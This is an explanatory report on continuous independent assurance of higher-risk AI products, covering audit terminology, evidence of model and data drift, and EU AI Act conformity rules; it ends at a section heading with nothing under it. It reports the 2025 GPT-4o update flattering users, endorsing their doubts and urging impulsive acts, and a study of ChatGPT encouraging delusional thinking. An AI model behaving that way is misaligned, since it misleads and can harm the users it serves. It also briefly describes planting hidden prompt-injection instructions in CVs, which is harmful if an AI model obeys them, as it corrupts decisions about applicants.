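# Continuous Third-Party Assurance for Higher-Risk AI Products

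## What third-party assurance of an AI product involves

Third-party assurance of an AI product means that a body independent of both its maker and its user gathers evidence about the product, judges that evidence, and states a conclusion on which other people can rely. The conclusion might be that a hospital's triage software misses no more urgent cases than the maker claims, or that a lending product complies with discrimination law. Accountants worked out the method for company accounts, and cyber security and quality management later adapted it, according to CDEI's *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021). (The CDEI, or Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, was a UK government body that advised on AI.)

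Third-party assurance is needed because most buyers of AI lack the information to check it themselves, and often the expertise to interpret that information. A hospital can therefore trust a product that does not deserve it or reject a good one, and CDEI treats both as problems.

Proposals for continuous assurance would legally require independent checks of higher-risk products, meaning those whose failure or misuse could do serious harm, for as long as the products stay in use. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public about AI accountability. Respondents disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before anyone had agreed on full criteria, and about whether governments should require them, according to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024). The agency recommended requiring audits for the riskier systems.

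### A CV-screening product and the companies behind it

A hypothetical but ordinary hiring tool helps explain the vocabulary. A software company sells the tool, which uses a language model to read job applications, scores each applicant against a job description and shows a recruiter a ranked list. The company pays a large AI developer for access to a general-purpose model rather than training its own. It adds the scoring instructions, some filters, a link to the employer's applicant database and the recruiter's screen. An employer subscribes to the tool and uses the ranking to decide whom to interview.

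The software company is the provider because it sells the product under its own name. The employer is the deployer, and the AI developer is the model supplier. Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, software that infers from its input how to generate recommendations can count as an "AI system". Recruitment is among the uses that make such a system high-risk under the Act. The system and the model can have different providers, each with its own duties, as the law firm CMS notes in *General-purpose AI models*.

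| Part of the set-up | Who controls it | Evidence that party is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| The general-purpose model, its training and its updates | Model supplier | Training records, safety and capability tests, plans for new versions |
| Scoring instructions, filters, database link, interface | Provider | Change history, results on test CVs, customer complaints |
| Choice of model version | Provider, among the versions the supplier still offers | Comparisons between versions |
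| Job description, cut-off score, guidance to recruiters | Employer | Settings for each vacancy, training materials |
| Decisions to interview and hire | Employer | Outcomes, recruiters' overrides, applicants' complaints |

Applicants write the CVs, and none of the three companies controls what goes into them.

An assurer who deals only with the provider can usually get only the information in the middle rows of this table. The top row is usually a trade secret, and each employer that bought the tool holds its own records for the bottom rows. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms have told the government that poor access to information holds back their work. Companies may withhold information for commercial reasons, or because they haven't been told clearly what an assurer needs and fear sharing too much.

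The assurer also has to decide what to assess. It could assess the model alone, by sending it CVs directly and studying the replies. It could assess the product, which is the model together with the provider's instructions, filters and user interface. Or it could assess the organisation, by checking whether the provider investigates complaints and tests each update before customers receive it.

European law explicitly distinguishes models from products. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act separates general-purpose models from AI systems for legal certainty, and the European Commission counts an interface as a component of a system. The recruiter's screen therefore helps make the CV tool a system as well as a model. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities.

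A finding about one of these objects may not hold for another. A model that scores CVs evenly under neutral instructions may stop doing so once the provider tells it to favour unbroken employment, which counts against people who took time off to raise children. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls drawing a conclusion about the whole from an examination of one part an abstraction error. The paper proposes independent audits of the companies that build the most capable models, and adds that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if someone has audited the model too. That looks too strong for some claims. An assurer can measure whether the CV tool shortlists fewer women than men without knowing anything about how the supplier trained the model. Without that knowledge, though, it has much less evidence about whether the supplier's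 next version will behave the same way.

### First-, second- and third-party checks

The usual names for the checkers come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. A provider that tests its own CV tool is a first party. An employer that tests the tool before buying it is a second party, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the product.

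In the ISO/IEC scheme, an outside consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is still doing first-party work. The definition is based on control and has no criterion for who pays, although payment comes up in nearly every argument about whether auditors are independent. The scheme also counts consumer regulators as second parties, on the ground that they represent the interests of users.

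All of these checks can count as assurance in the broad sense. The UK government includes work by developers and deployers as well as by outside firms, but gives outside firms a special role in independent verification. It does this partly for credibility, since the public cares as much about who did the checking as about how they did it.

### Evaluation, audit, conformity assessment and certification

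People in the field use these terms loosely, and a provider can benefit from this if customers mistake a limited check for an extensive one.

An evaluation measures or analyses some property of a model, a system or an organisation. One example is running two thousand test CVs through the tool and comparing the scores of men and women. Brundage and colleagues distinguish evaluation from verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and use "assessment" for work that involves either or both. In an audit, as they use the term, someone qualified systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then provides assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The CV test could supply evidence for an audit, but it would not show whether any gap it found was acceptable.

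Conformity assessment means demonstrating that a product, process or organisation fulfils specified requirements. It includes testing and inspection. A provider can carry out the assessment alone and issue a declaration. When a third party issues the statement, ISO/IEC call it certification. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that the certifier is competent and impartial.

Even the institutions that define these terms use them differently. ISO's *Conformity assessment*, a web page for general readers, uses "certification" to mean third-party conformity assessment as a whole, while the formal vocabulary uses the word only for the statement. CDEI places conformity assessment before a product enters the market, but ISO/IEC also have terms for checks that come afterwards. "Audit" can mean very different amounts of work. In CDEI's list of techniques, a bias audit looks for unfair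 bias in a system's inputs and outputs, while a compliance audit reviews whether a company follows its own policies or the law. An employer therefore can't learn from a supplier's clean bias audit whether applicants' data are secure.

The EU AI Act does not define "assurance," as Casovan and Güçlütürk point out in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. They distinguish compliance, which means meeting set rules, from assurance, a broader evaluation that builds confidence in a system's reliability and safety.

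### From a claim to a statement others can rely on

Accountants still have the most developed description of how an assessment works. Their international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial figures is ISAE 3000, available as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *Assurance Engagements other than Audits or Reviews of Historical Financial Information* (2022). Its parts apply to the CV tool with little difficulty.

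Suppose the provider claims that the tool treats women and men fairly. The assurer can check the provider's measurements, which accountants call an attestation engagement, or take its own, which they call a direct engagement. For AI, the choice matters because it determines whether the provider or the assurer picks the test CVs.

"Fairly" is too vague to check, so the parties need criteria, which are the benchmarks for the judgement. ISAE 3000 gives the example of customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases over three months. Fairness in hiring also has more than one possible benchmark. One requires the tool to shortlist women and men at equal rates, while another requires it to overlook qualified women no more often than qualified men. If the share of qualified applicants differs between the two groups, a tool can meet either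 benchmark and fail the other, so an employer learns very little from a report of "fair" that doesn't name the benchmark.

Assurance also requires evidence, which accountants judge by its sufficiency (whether there is enough) and its appropriateness (whether it is relevant and reliable). Ten thousand CVs that the provider's staff made up would be a large amount of evidence, but of poor quality if real applicants write differently.

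The assurer has to judge the risk that it will give a clean conclusion on a false claim. Under ISAE 3000, this risk can have up to three components. For the CV tool, they would be the chance that a ranking tool of this kind is biased to begin with, the chance that the provider's own controls fail to catch the bias, and the chance that the assurer's tests also miss it. The assurer directly influences only the last of these, so it has to test more thoroughly if the other two look high. ISAE 3000 treats this assessment as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement.

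The assurer produces a written statement for named or foreseeable readers, in this case employers and perhaps applicants or a regulator. Its conclusion can be favourable, qualified (favourable "except for" some matter) or adverse. If the model supplier refuses to provide records that could change the result, the assurer has to qualify its conclusion or decline to give one. The provider remains responsible for the product even when the conclusion is favourable, and under the ISO/IEC vocabulary the statement is not by itself a legal guarantee.

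### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two assurers can examine the same claim against the same criteria and justify different amounts of confidence because one did more work. Financial auditors recognise two levels of assurance. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the assurer reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law" (the model wording in the text from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants). In a limited assurance engagement, the assurer accepts more risk and states only that, based on the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the entity has not complied. For company accounts, the higher level is called an audit and the lower a review, according to Masomo Msingi's copy of the *International Framework for Assurance Engagements*.

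Limited assurance relies mainly on questioning staff and checking whether figures look plausible. It uses smaller samples than reasonable assurance and involves little or no testing of controls. For the CV tool, that might mean reading the provider's test report, interviewing its engineers and rerunning a few tests. Reasonable assurance would probably require a large set of CVs that the provider had never seen, tests of whether the provider's release checks work in practice, and hiring outcomes from several employers.

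Limited assurance can range from barely more than trivial to just short of reasonable, so ISAE 3000 ordinarily calls for a fuller description of the work in a limited assurance report than in a reasonable assurance report. Criteria must meet the same test of suitability at both levels, so a fairness measure that is unsuitable for reasonable assurance is also unsuitable for limited assurance.

Reasonable assurance does not mean certainty, because assurers test selectively, controls have inherent limits, and much of the evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Selective testing is a particular worry with language models, since applicants can describe the same career in endless ways and no test set will contain them all. Accountants do not ordinarily express the level of assurance as a number, so a vendor who advertises a product as "99% assured" is using the term differently. Brundage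 and colleagues propose a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels, with limited assurance at the bottom. They use "expectations gap" for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors undertake to do.

### What "continuous" can mean

An assurance report covers a date or a period. ISAE 3000 suggests that a report on a company's internal controls may need to warn readers that the controls' past effectiveness is no guide to later periods, because conditions change and compliance can slip. Product certification has long addressed this problem through what ISO/IEC call surveillance. The certifier systematically repeats its checks to keep its statement of conformity valid, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the product no longer meets the requirements.

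For AI, "continuous" can refer to any of three activities, and people who use the word do not always specify which.

Automated measurement runs continuously. For example, software could record each day what share of women and what share of men the CV tool puts near the top of its lists, and raise an alert when the gap widens. Scheduled review happens on fixed dates, such as a yearly visit in which the assurer goes through complaints the provider has received and repeats its main tests. Event-triggered review follows a change or an incident. For example, if the supplier retires the old model, the assurer tests the tool on the new one.

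Brundage and colleagues would match the type of review to how fast things change. They would examine slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, review new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use automated monitoring for configuration and day-to-day behaviour. They want all three together, and each has an obvious gap on its own. For example, a yearly review in January would miss a change of model in February, and a review after an event depends on somebody noticing and reporting it.

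Automated measurement is easily mistaken for third-party assurance. CDEI gives the example of Fiddler, a commercial platform that continuously monitors a company's machine-learning models and warns when the incoming data shift. A provider that runs such a platform on its own product is carrying out a first-party check, even if the monitoring is continuous. The readings become part of third-party assurance when an independent assurer has tested how the provider produces them, can see them, and must decide whether its earlier conclusion still holds.

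## Why a one-off assessment goes out of date, and the case against a continuing duty

Suppose an assurer tests the CV-screening tool in January and correctly concludes that it shortlists women and men at equal rates. By June that conclusion could be wrong, even if nobody has lied or made a mistake. The model supplier may have released a new version, or the software company may have rewritten its scoring instructions. The mix of applicants may have changed, recruiters may have found a new use for the scores, or some applicants may have learned to trick the tool. All of these have happened to real products, though researchers have measured some far better than others.

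### Updates to the model

In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. The study is now mainly of historical interest. Critics objected that it had measured changes in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, and OpenAI had openly labelled the versions as different. Some of the difference between the versions' answers was also noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that the 2023 study found a single version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when the researchers repeated a question.

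The critics' distinction matters less to an assurer than to a computer scientist, because the CV tool's behaviour determines who gets an interview, whatever the model could do under better instructions. However, a change in behaviour can be an improvement. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language-model products safely, treats a change after an update as a reason to inspect the affected requests, not as a failure in itself.

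More recently, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) found an unannounced change in ChatGPT's behaviour while testing whether it encourages delusional thinking. A second model played a troubled user over 20 turns of conversation, and graders scored ChatGPT's replies for bad behaviour, such as flattery, and good behaviour, such as pushing back. The researchers ran the test twice, two months apart, using the same model name and API endpoint (an access point for other companies' software). The balance between bad and good behaviour reversed completely. A report based on either round would have misled anyone who used the model during the other. Buyers did have some warning, since the model name ended in "latest" and OpenAI could point it at newer versions.

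Suppliers also offer endpoints that are supposed to stay fixed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift means that the model or the equipment running it has changed. They found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. None were at OpenAI, and 34 involved models that anyone can download and host, so companies that host other developers' models account for most of the suspected changes. The method can't show what changed or whether users would notice. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

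An assurer who relies on a supplier's published safety tests may be unable to confirm that they apply to the model in use. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model developers and found that all of them gave their models dated or versioned names, and most published numerical safety results. None gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering requests was the one in those results. This finding concerns disclosure and does not show how often the tested model differs from the one in use.

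The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had much more visible effects. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI finished rolling the update out to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April. The new version was sycophantic, flattering people, endorsing their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI had seen the problem and edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. Its early diagnosis was that several changes had combined badly, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

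OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before it released the GPT-4o update, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. An assessment of the previous version would not have helped users of the new one. Repeating that assessment on the new version wouldn't have helped either, because it had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in under a year, so a yearly audit would have missed most of them.

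### Changes to the software around the model

A product can get worse while its model stays the same. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained about its quality for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes the trouble to three unrelated product changes and reports that the model's weights, its learned parameters, were unaffected. One change altered how much reasoning the tool did by default. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn. The software developer Willison (2026) noted that this made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The third change, an instruction to write less, hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed it after four days.

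An assurer who tested only the underlying model would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the faults at first, either in everyday use of the tool or in their evaluations.

Sometimes the company has not approved the change. Chauvin and colleagues cite three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the other.

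### Changes in the data

The most careful measurements come from medicine, where hospitals eventually learn what happened to the patients. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a tool that the US Veterans Health Administration uses to estimate who is likely to be hospitalised or die within 90 days. The study applied the same formula to the records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. Among the tenth of veterans with the highest scores, the share who were later hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The researchers put the increase in false alarms at 18,288.

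The tool showed no significant drift before the pandemic, and most of the movement came when COVID-19 changed how people used hospitals. Much of the fall also follows from a drop in the share of all veterans who were hospitalised or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%. Because the tool always flags the top tenth, fewer such cases meant more false alarms, even though it still caught roughly the same proportion of the veterans who came to harm. Staff who acted on the flags made more wasted visits, and an auditor who looked only at overall accuracy, which stayed stable, would have missed this.

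*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives two measures for each system. AUROC is the chance that the system ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The calibration slope, which shows whether the predicted risks are the right size, should be close to 1. A lower figure means the predictions are too extreme.

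| System | AUROC before deployment | AUROC after month six | Slope before deployment | Slope after month six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on hospital wards | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis risk | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

The systems' risk estimates lost accuracy before their ability to rank patients by risk declined, which matters in a hospital that sends help whenever a predicted risk crosses a fixed threshold. The decline correlated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in patient demographics, so a hospital could degrade its own software by changing how nurses record observations, even if it saw the same kinds of patients. The study has one author and one organisation behind it. It also excluded any system that its owners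 had retrained, so its results apply only to neglected models and don't measure how well maintenance works.

Evidence from finance is thinner and more mixed. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which a credit model trained on 2008 data scored Lending Club loans up to 2018. An index of how far the scores had moved from their original pattern rose from 0.014 to 0.759. This shows that the borrowers or the lending had changed, but not that the model had become less accurate. On a second dataset, the index barely moved. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), a fraud detector's F1 score, which reflects both missed frauds and false alarms, fell from 0.27 to 0.20 over four successive periods without updates. Retraining slowed the decline but did not stop it.

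By contrast, *Your Spending Needs Attention* (2025) reports that a lender's model for predicting defaults kept its advantage over an older model throughout a six-month test on later data. Six months is short, and both models could have declined together, but the result is some evidence against assuming that every model degrades. People often cite a finding that 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset degraded over time. *High Time for Pathology AI* cautions that this isn't an estimate of how many deployed tools will degrade, and calls decay a potential risk rather than an inevitable event.

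### New uses and people who learn the system

Users can start using a product in ways its assessors never examined. OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons from the sycophancy episode was how many people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. An assessment of ChatGPT as a writing assistant could have been sound and still have covered little that was relevant to this use.

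Users' reactions also change. According to *From model failure to system harm*, clinicians accept fewer alerts as the alerts repeat. A warning system could therefore prevent less harm in its second year than in its first, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

Other people study the product to beat it. A data scientist at a Kenyan bank, interviewed in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), said customers had realised that moving money through their accounts more often would raise their credit limits. The bank responded by adding other factors that capped the effect. Without any hacking, the customers had broken the link between account activity and creditworthiness on which the score depended. With the CV tool, an applicant might hide an instruction to the model in white text. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone plants commands in material that the model reads. An assurer learns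 little about new tricks by testing the product against last year's.

### What the Australian regulator found

In late 2025, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA, 2026) studied how a group of large banks, insurers and pension funds were coping with these problems, and it wrote to the whole industry the following April. The firms were relying on point-in-time and sample-based checks, which APRA called "ill suited to probabilistic models that learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few had continuous monitoring that could catch drift, bias or failing controls promptly. Boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations, and APRA found little sign of contracts that dealt specifically with audit rights or updates to the supplier's model.

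This is a supervisor's judgement about large firms, some of which already use AI to process loans and insurance claims, so it carries more weight than a vendor's survey would. The letter establishes a gap in checking, but it gives no count of firms and no measure of the harm the gap has done.

### Does a third party have to do the checking?

Nearly all of this evidence supports the claim that checks must continue, but much less of it shows that an outsider must make them. OpenAI spotted the sycophantic update through its own monitoring and its users' feedback. Anthropic itself traced the faults in Claude Code, though after weeks of complaints. The team that measured drift in the veterans' algorithm included researchers from the Department of Veterans Affairs.

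APRA's own remedy was largely internal, and it did not ask firms to hire an outside assurer. APRA told them to monitor continuously, in proportion to how critical each use is, and to give their risk and internal audit teams the skills and tools to assess AI independently. The European standards body ETSI has likewise published a continuous assessment method that a provider can run alone. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* explains that the provider can assess itself, open its evidence to an outside auditor, or use the evidence to support a certificate.

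Undisclosed changes by suppliers are the main exception. Outside researchers found the shifting endpoints, and the hosting companies that replied would not explain the changes. This is decent evidence that someone other than the supplier should monitor for such changes. The deployer could do this, though, which would make it a second-party check rather than a third-party one.

The better argument for outsiders is about motives. Brundage and colleagues argue that a developer under pressure to release has reason to narrow its safety team's work or hurry the approval, and that people who work closely together stop noticing one another's mistakes. They point to tests by the UK and US governments' AI institutes that found safety problems, which developers then fixed before release. Several of these researchers work for organisations that audit or evaluate AI, so they have an interest too. But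 their argument would be just as good if products never changed, and the government tests took place before release, so it supports independent assessment without settling how often to do it.

Both arguments apply when somebody has to decide whether a change matters. In April 2025 OpenAI had to weigh its testers' unease about an update against good ratings from users, and it had a commercial interest in an update that users liked. An outside assurer would not have shared that interest, but it might well have trusted the same ratings. The episode is therefore better evidence of a conflict of interest than it is evidence that an outside assurer would have decided differently.

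Someone also has to check the monitoring itself, because a drift detector with a badly chosen threshold can miss drift indefinitely. Brown (2026), in *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time*, points out that ETSI's method requires a formal review of the measures and thresholds before monitoring starts, and another after any significant change. He concludes that an independent professional has to evaluate the monitoring system. Brown founded BABL AI, which sells such evaluations, and his conclusion goes further than the method. ETSI requires an outside auditor to verify the set-up only when the provider chooses the third-party route. He is right that the people who built the detector shouldn't be the only ones to judge it, but a separate team in the same company might be enough for a low-risk product.

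### Objections to a legal duty

Even someone who wants continuing, independent checks might prefer to leave them voluntary. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) records comments for and against a mandate. Supporters told the US agency that companies have little reason to commission outside audits unless the law or their customers insist, and that the market may reward lax auditors. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release. NTIA recommended requiring audits for riskier systems but was more hesitant about repeating them. Its *Recommendations* (2024) lists periodic proof of the claims made for deployed systems only as an idea that deserves further consideration.

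Many opponents said the methods weren't ready. HRPA argued that no mature and accepted standards existed for judging bias in hiring tools, and the industry group TechNet called a mandate premature. NTIA accepted that the audit industry was immature and that some requirements might have to start later, but replied that a requirement would itself push the industry to mature. That is plausible, but it's a prediction, and an early mandate could also entrench poor tests once companies had built their compliance departments around them.

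The objection is somewhat weaker now because ETSI published its method in January 2026. A company can use the method to turn requirements into measurements, but it still has to choose the thresholds itself, so the method doesn't settle how large a gap between women and men is too large. Brundage and colleagues, who favour auditing, concede that there are no universally accepted and detailed criteria for the most capable systems and no consensus on how big a change should trigger recertification. A one-off audit needs only the criteria, but a continuing duty also needs a rule for when to recertify.

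Worse, bad audits could do harm by reassuring people. The GPT-4o update passed OpenAI's tests. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times more often in the ChatGPT interface than through the API, so an assurer who tested it through the more convenient API would have described a product different from the one ordinary users had. Buyers may also trust a legally required certificate more than a voluntary one, and check the product less carefully themselves.

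Brundage and colleagues propose that every conclusion should state the model version, safety settings and other conditions it depends on, and should lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This would be a real improvement on a dated certificate that doesn't state its conditions. But it works only if the assurer can tell when a condition has failed, and Abraham and Bucknall's findings suggest that assurers often can't tell when the condition concerns the underlying model. Six of the nine developers they studied also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or may discourage outside testing. A mandate that gave assurers no right to information would leave this objection largely unanswered.

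Commenters worry most about cost where a rule ignores risk. A spelling assistant and a sepsis alarm might both count as AI products, and a fixed fee would burden small companies most. NTIA answered that governments can keep the cost down, for example by sharing the work of writing standards, building on companies' internal checks, and letting auditors run specific queries on a system without receiving all the underlying data. One commenter suggested tiers of auditing. These measures deal fairly well with the complaint about risk, since the spelling assistant doesn't have to face the same duty as the sepsis alarm. They do less about the recurring cost of continuous assurance. A careless rule could also delay repairs. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about a day, and requiring a new outside assessment first would have kept the sycophantic version in use for longer.

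The cheaper alternative is to require only internal monitoring. The Business Roundtable, which represents large American companies, wanted industry to assess itself, while the software association BSA would have made internal impact assessments compulsory for high-risk uses. Deployers could also do part of the work. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a scheme where a company that builds on someone else's model tests each update and blocks any version that fails. This would catch many of the faults described above, and Chauvin and colleagues have shown that just detecting a change in a model can cost very little.

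Australia's experience counts against relying on internal monitoring. The firms APRA supervises are well funded and closely watched, yet few of them had continuous monitoring in place, and many of their internal audit teams lacked the skills to assess AI. For many products, it seems right that the regulator should respond by enforcing internal monitoring before it considers outside assessors. But this leaves a gap where the people at risk are not the company's customers. A rejected job applicant, for example, has no contract with the maker of the CV-screening tool, no access to its test results, and little reason to take the company's word for them.

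Governments could instead rely on liability, making companies pay for the harm they cause and letting them decide which checks are worth buying. This avoids writing audit criteria in advance and gives companies a reason to keep checking after release. But liability works only if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the product. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* warns that adverse event reports are probably not enough to monitor such tools, because people report so few of the problems that medical devices cause. Harm is even harder to notice for a rejected applicant than for a patient, because someone who can't see how the decision was made can't tell a fair rejection from an unfair one.

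NTIA expected liability and audits to support each other, with lawsuits drawing on audit evidence and the needs of the courts shaping audits. Brundage and colleagues add that an audit can help a company show that it took reasonable care. If a product had changed since its last audit, a court would have to ask whether the certificate still described the version that caused the harm.

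## Requiring assurance through product-safety law

Governments can make assessment a condition of sale rather than wait for lawsuits. European law already does this for lifts, toys and medical devices. The manufacturer has to show that a product meets broad legal requirements before putting the CE marking on it and selling it in the EU. For many riskier products, the manufacturer also needs the agreement of a notified body, an independent organisation, usually a private company, that an EU country has designated to assess particular kinds of product.

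The EU AI Act applies the same method to high-risk AI systems. Its requirements concern risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cyber security. Most of them are too general to test against, so the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to turn them into detailed technical standards. A standard the Commission accepts becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider who follows it is presumed to have met the requirements it covers.

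This gives regulators a powerful threat, because a company can't lawfully sell its product without the assessment. But the method centres on the day the product first goes on sale, and most of the changes that make an assessment out of date come later.

### Which AI systems are high-risk

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of what people use it for. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of both rules.

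To qualify under the rule for products, an AI system must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act. That law must also require a third party to assess the product. Software that decides when a lift's doors can safely close would probably qualify. The 2026 amendments exclude features that only add convenience or efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety, so software that only predicts which floor people will want would not qualify.

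The rule for uses relies on a list in Annex III, which covers biometrics, education, employment, law enforcement and several other areas. Recruitment is on the list, so the CV-screening tool is high-risk by default. A provider can avoid this classification by showing that its system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. But a system that profiles people cannot be exempted. In EU law, profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone will perform at work, which a tool that scores applicants almost certainly does.

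A provider that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but it does not need outside approval first. Providers also had little official guidance. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on classification by 2 February, but they were still a draft in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

### Who carries out the assessment

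Article 43 requires providers to assess their own systems for every use in Annex III except biometrics, following a procedure in Annex VI called internal control. The software company that sells the CV tool checks that its quality management system, the set of procedures by which it designs, tests, releases and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements. It compares the tool's technical documentation with the legal requirements and confirms that the tool's development process and monitoring plans match that documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, adds a CE marking and registers the tool.

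No independent party takes part in this process. Article 9 requires the company to test the tool against measures and thresholds fixed in advance, but the company chooses them. It could decide that a five-point gap between the shortlisting rates of women and men is acceptable, test the tool, find a gap of four points and sign the declaration. Harmonised standards may eventually narrow that freedom. An employer who sees the CE marking on the tool should understand it as the provider's own statement.

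Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces or infer emotions, follow a different procedure. If the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, or the substitute specifications that the Commission can issue, it can choose between internal control and a notified body. Otherwise it must use a notified body. *Article 43 Conformity assessment* lists when this applies: neither standards nor specifications exist, the provider has ignored them or applied only part of a standard, or the Commission has published the standard with a restriction. Oddly, this means that every provider of a biometric system needs an outside assessor until standards or specifications exist, after which many can do without one.

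Under Annex VII, a notified body that assesses a biometric system examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It can ask for more tests or run its own, and it can inspect the trained model if other reasonable means of checking have failed. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. For systems that immigration, asylum or law enforcement authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

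The legislator explained in recital 125 that it gave notified bodies only a small role outside product safety during an initial phase because existing certifiers were experienced in product safety and systems such as hiring tools posed different kinds of risk. This is a reasonable worry about capacity, since someone who can certify a pressure vessel may know nothing about discrimination, but it doesn't show that providers judge the fairness of their own systems well.

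### AI inside regulated products

For AI in a product covered by Section A of Annex I, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that product's safety law and adds the AI Act's requirements to it. These procedures vary widely. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues mapped them product by product in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (2026). They work for Germany's national accreditation body but write in their own names.

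They found that many of the procedures suit physical goods better than software. In one common combination, a notified body examines a specimen of the product, and the manufacturer then declares that everything it makes afterwards matches the specimen. No outsider audits the manufacturer's quality management system or makes later checks. Jacobs and colleagues argue that a single inspection can't establish whether an opaque or continuously learning system is safe, so an assessor also has to examine how the organisation handles unexpected behaviour and keep monitoring the system in use.

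The EU dealt with part of this problem in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments adopted in July 2026 mainly to simplify the Act. The Commission had proposed adding an audit of the quality management system but dropping the provisions on technical documentation and tests. Jacobs and colleagues warned that, under this proposal, some assessors could approve an organisation without examining its AI. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), keeps the documentation and testing provisions, adds the audit, and applies Annex VII's rules on continuing surveillance. For AI in lifts and medical devices, this change could matter more to continuous assurance than anything else in the package, although one recital calls part of it a technical correction.

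Its reach is uncertain, though. Some safety laws let a manufacturer avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards. The Omnibus confirms that this option remains when the product includes high-risk AI, provided the manufacturer has also applied standards or specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for the system. The new surveillance rules depend on a notified body to carry them out, and the regulation doesn't explain how they work for a manufacturer that has none. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also adopt rules that set aside particular AI Act duties, possibly including those on quality management, where a product's own safety law protects people equally well.

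Other products fall outside these rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, alongside vehicles and aircraft, where the AI Act's requirements take effect mainly through each sector's own legislation. Jacobs and colleagues also point to custom-made medical software. Some of this software informs decisions that could kill a patient, and the medical devices law puts that software in the highest risk class. But the law requires third-party assessment of custom-made devices only if they are both in that class and implantable. Because Article 6 of the AI Act makes third-party assessment a condition for products to count as high-risk, and the Omnibus kept that condition, the software also escapes the Act's high-risk requirements.

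### What continues after sale

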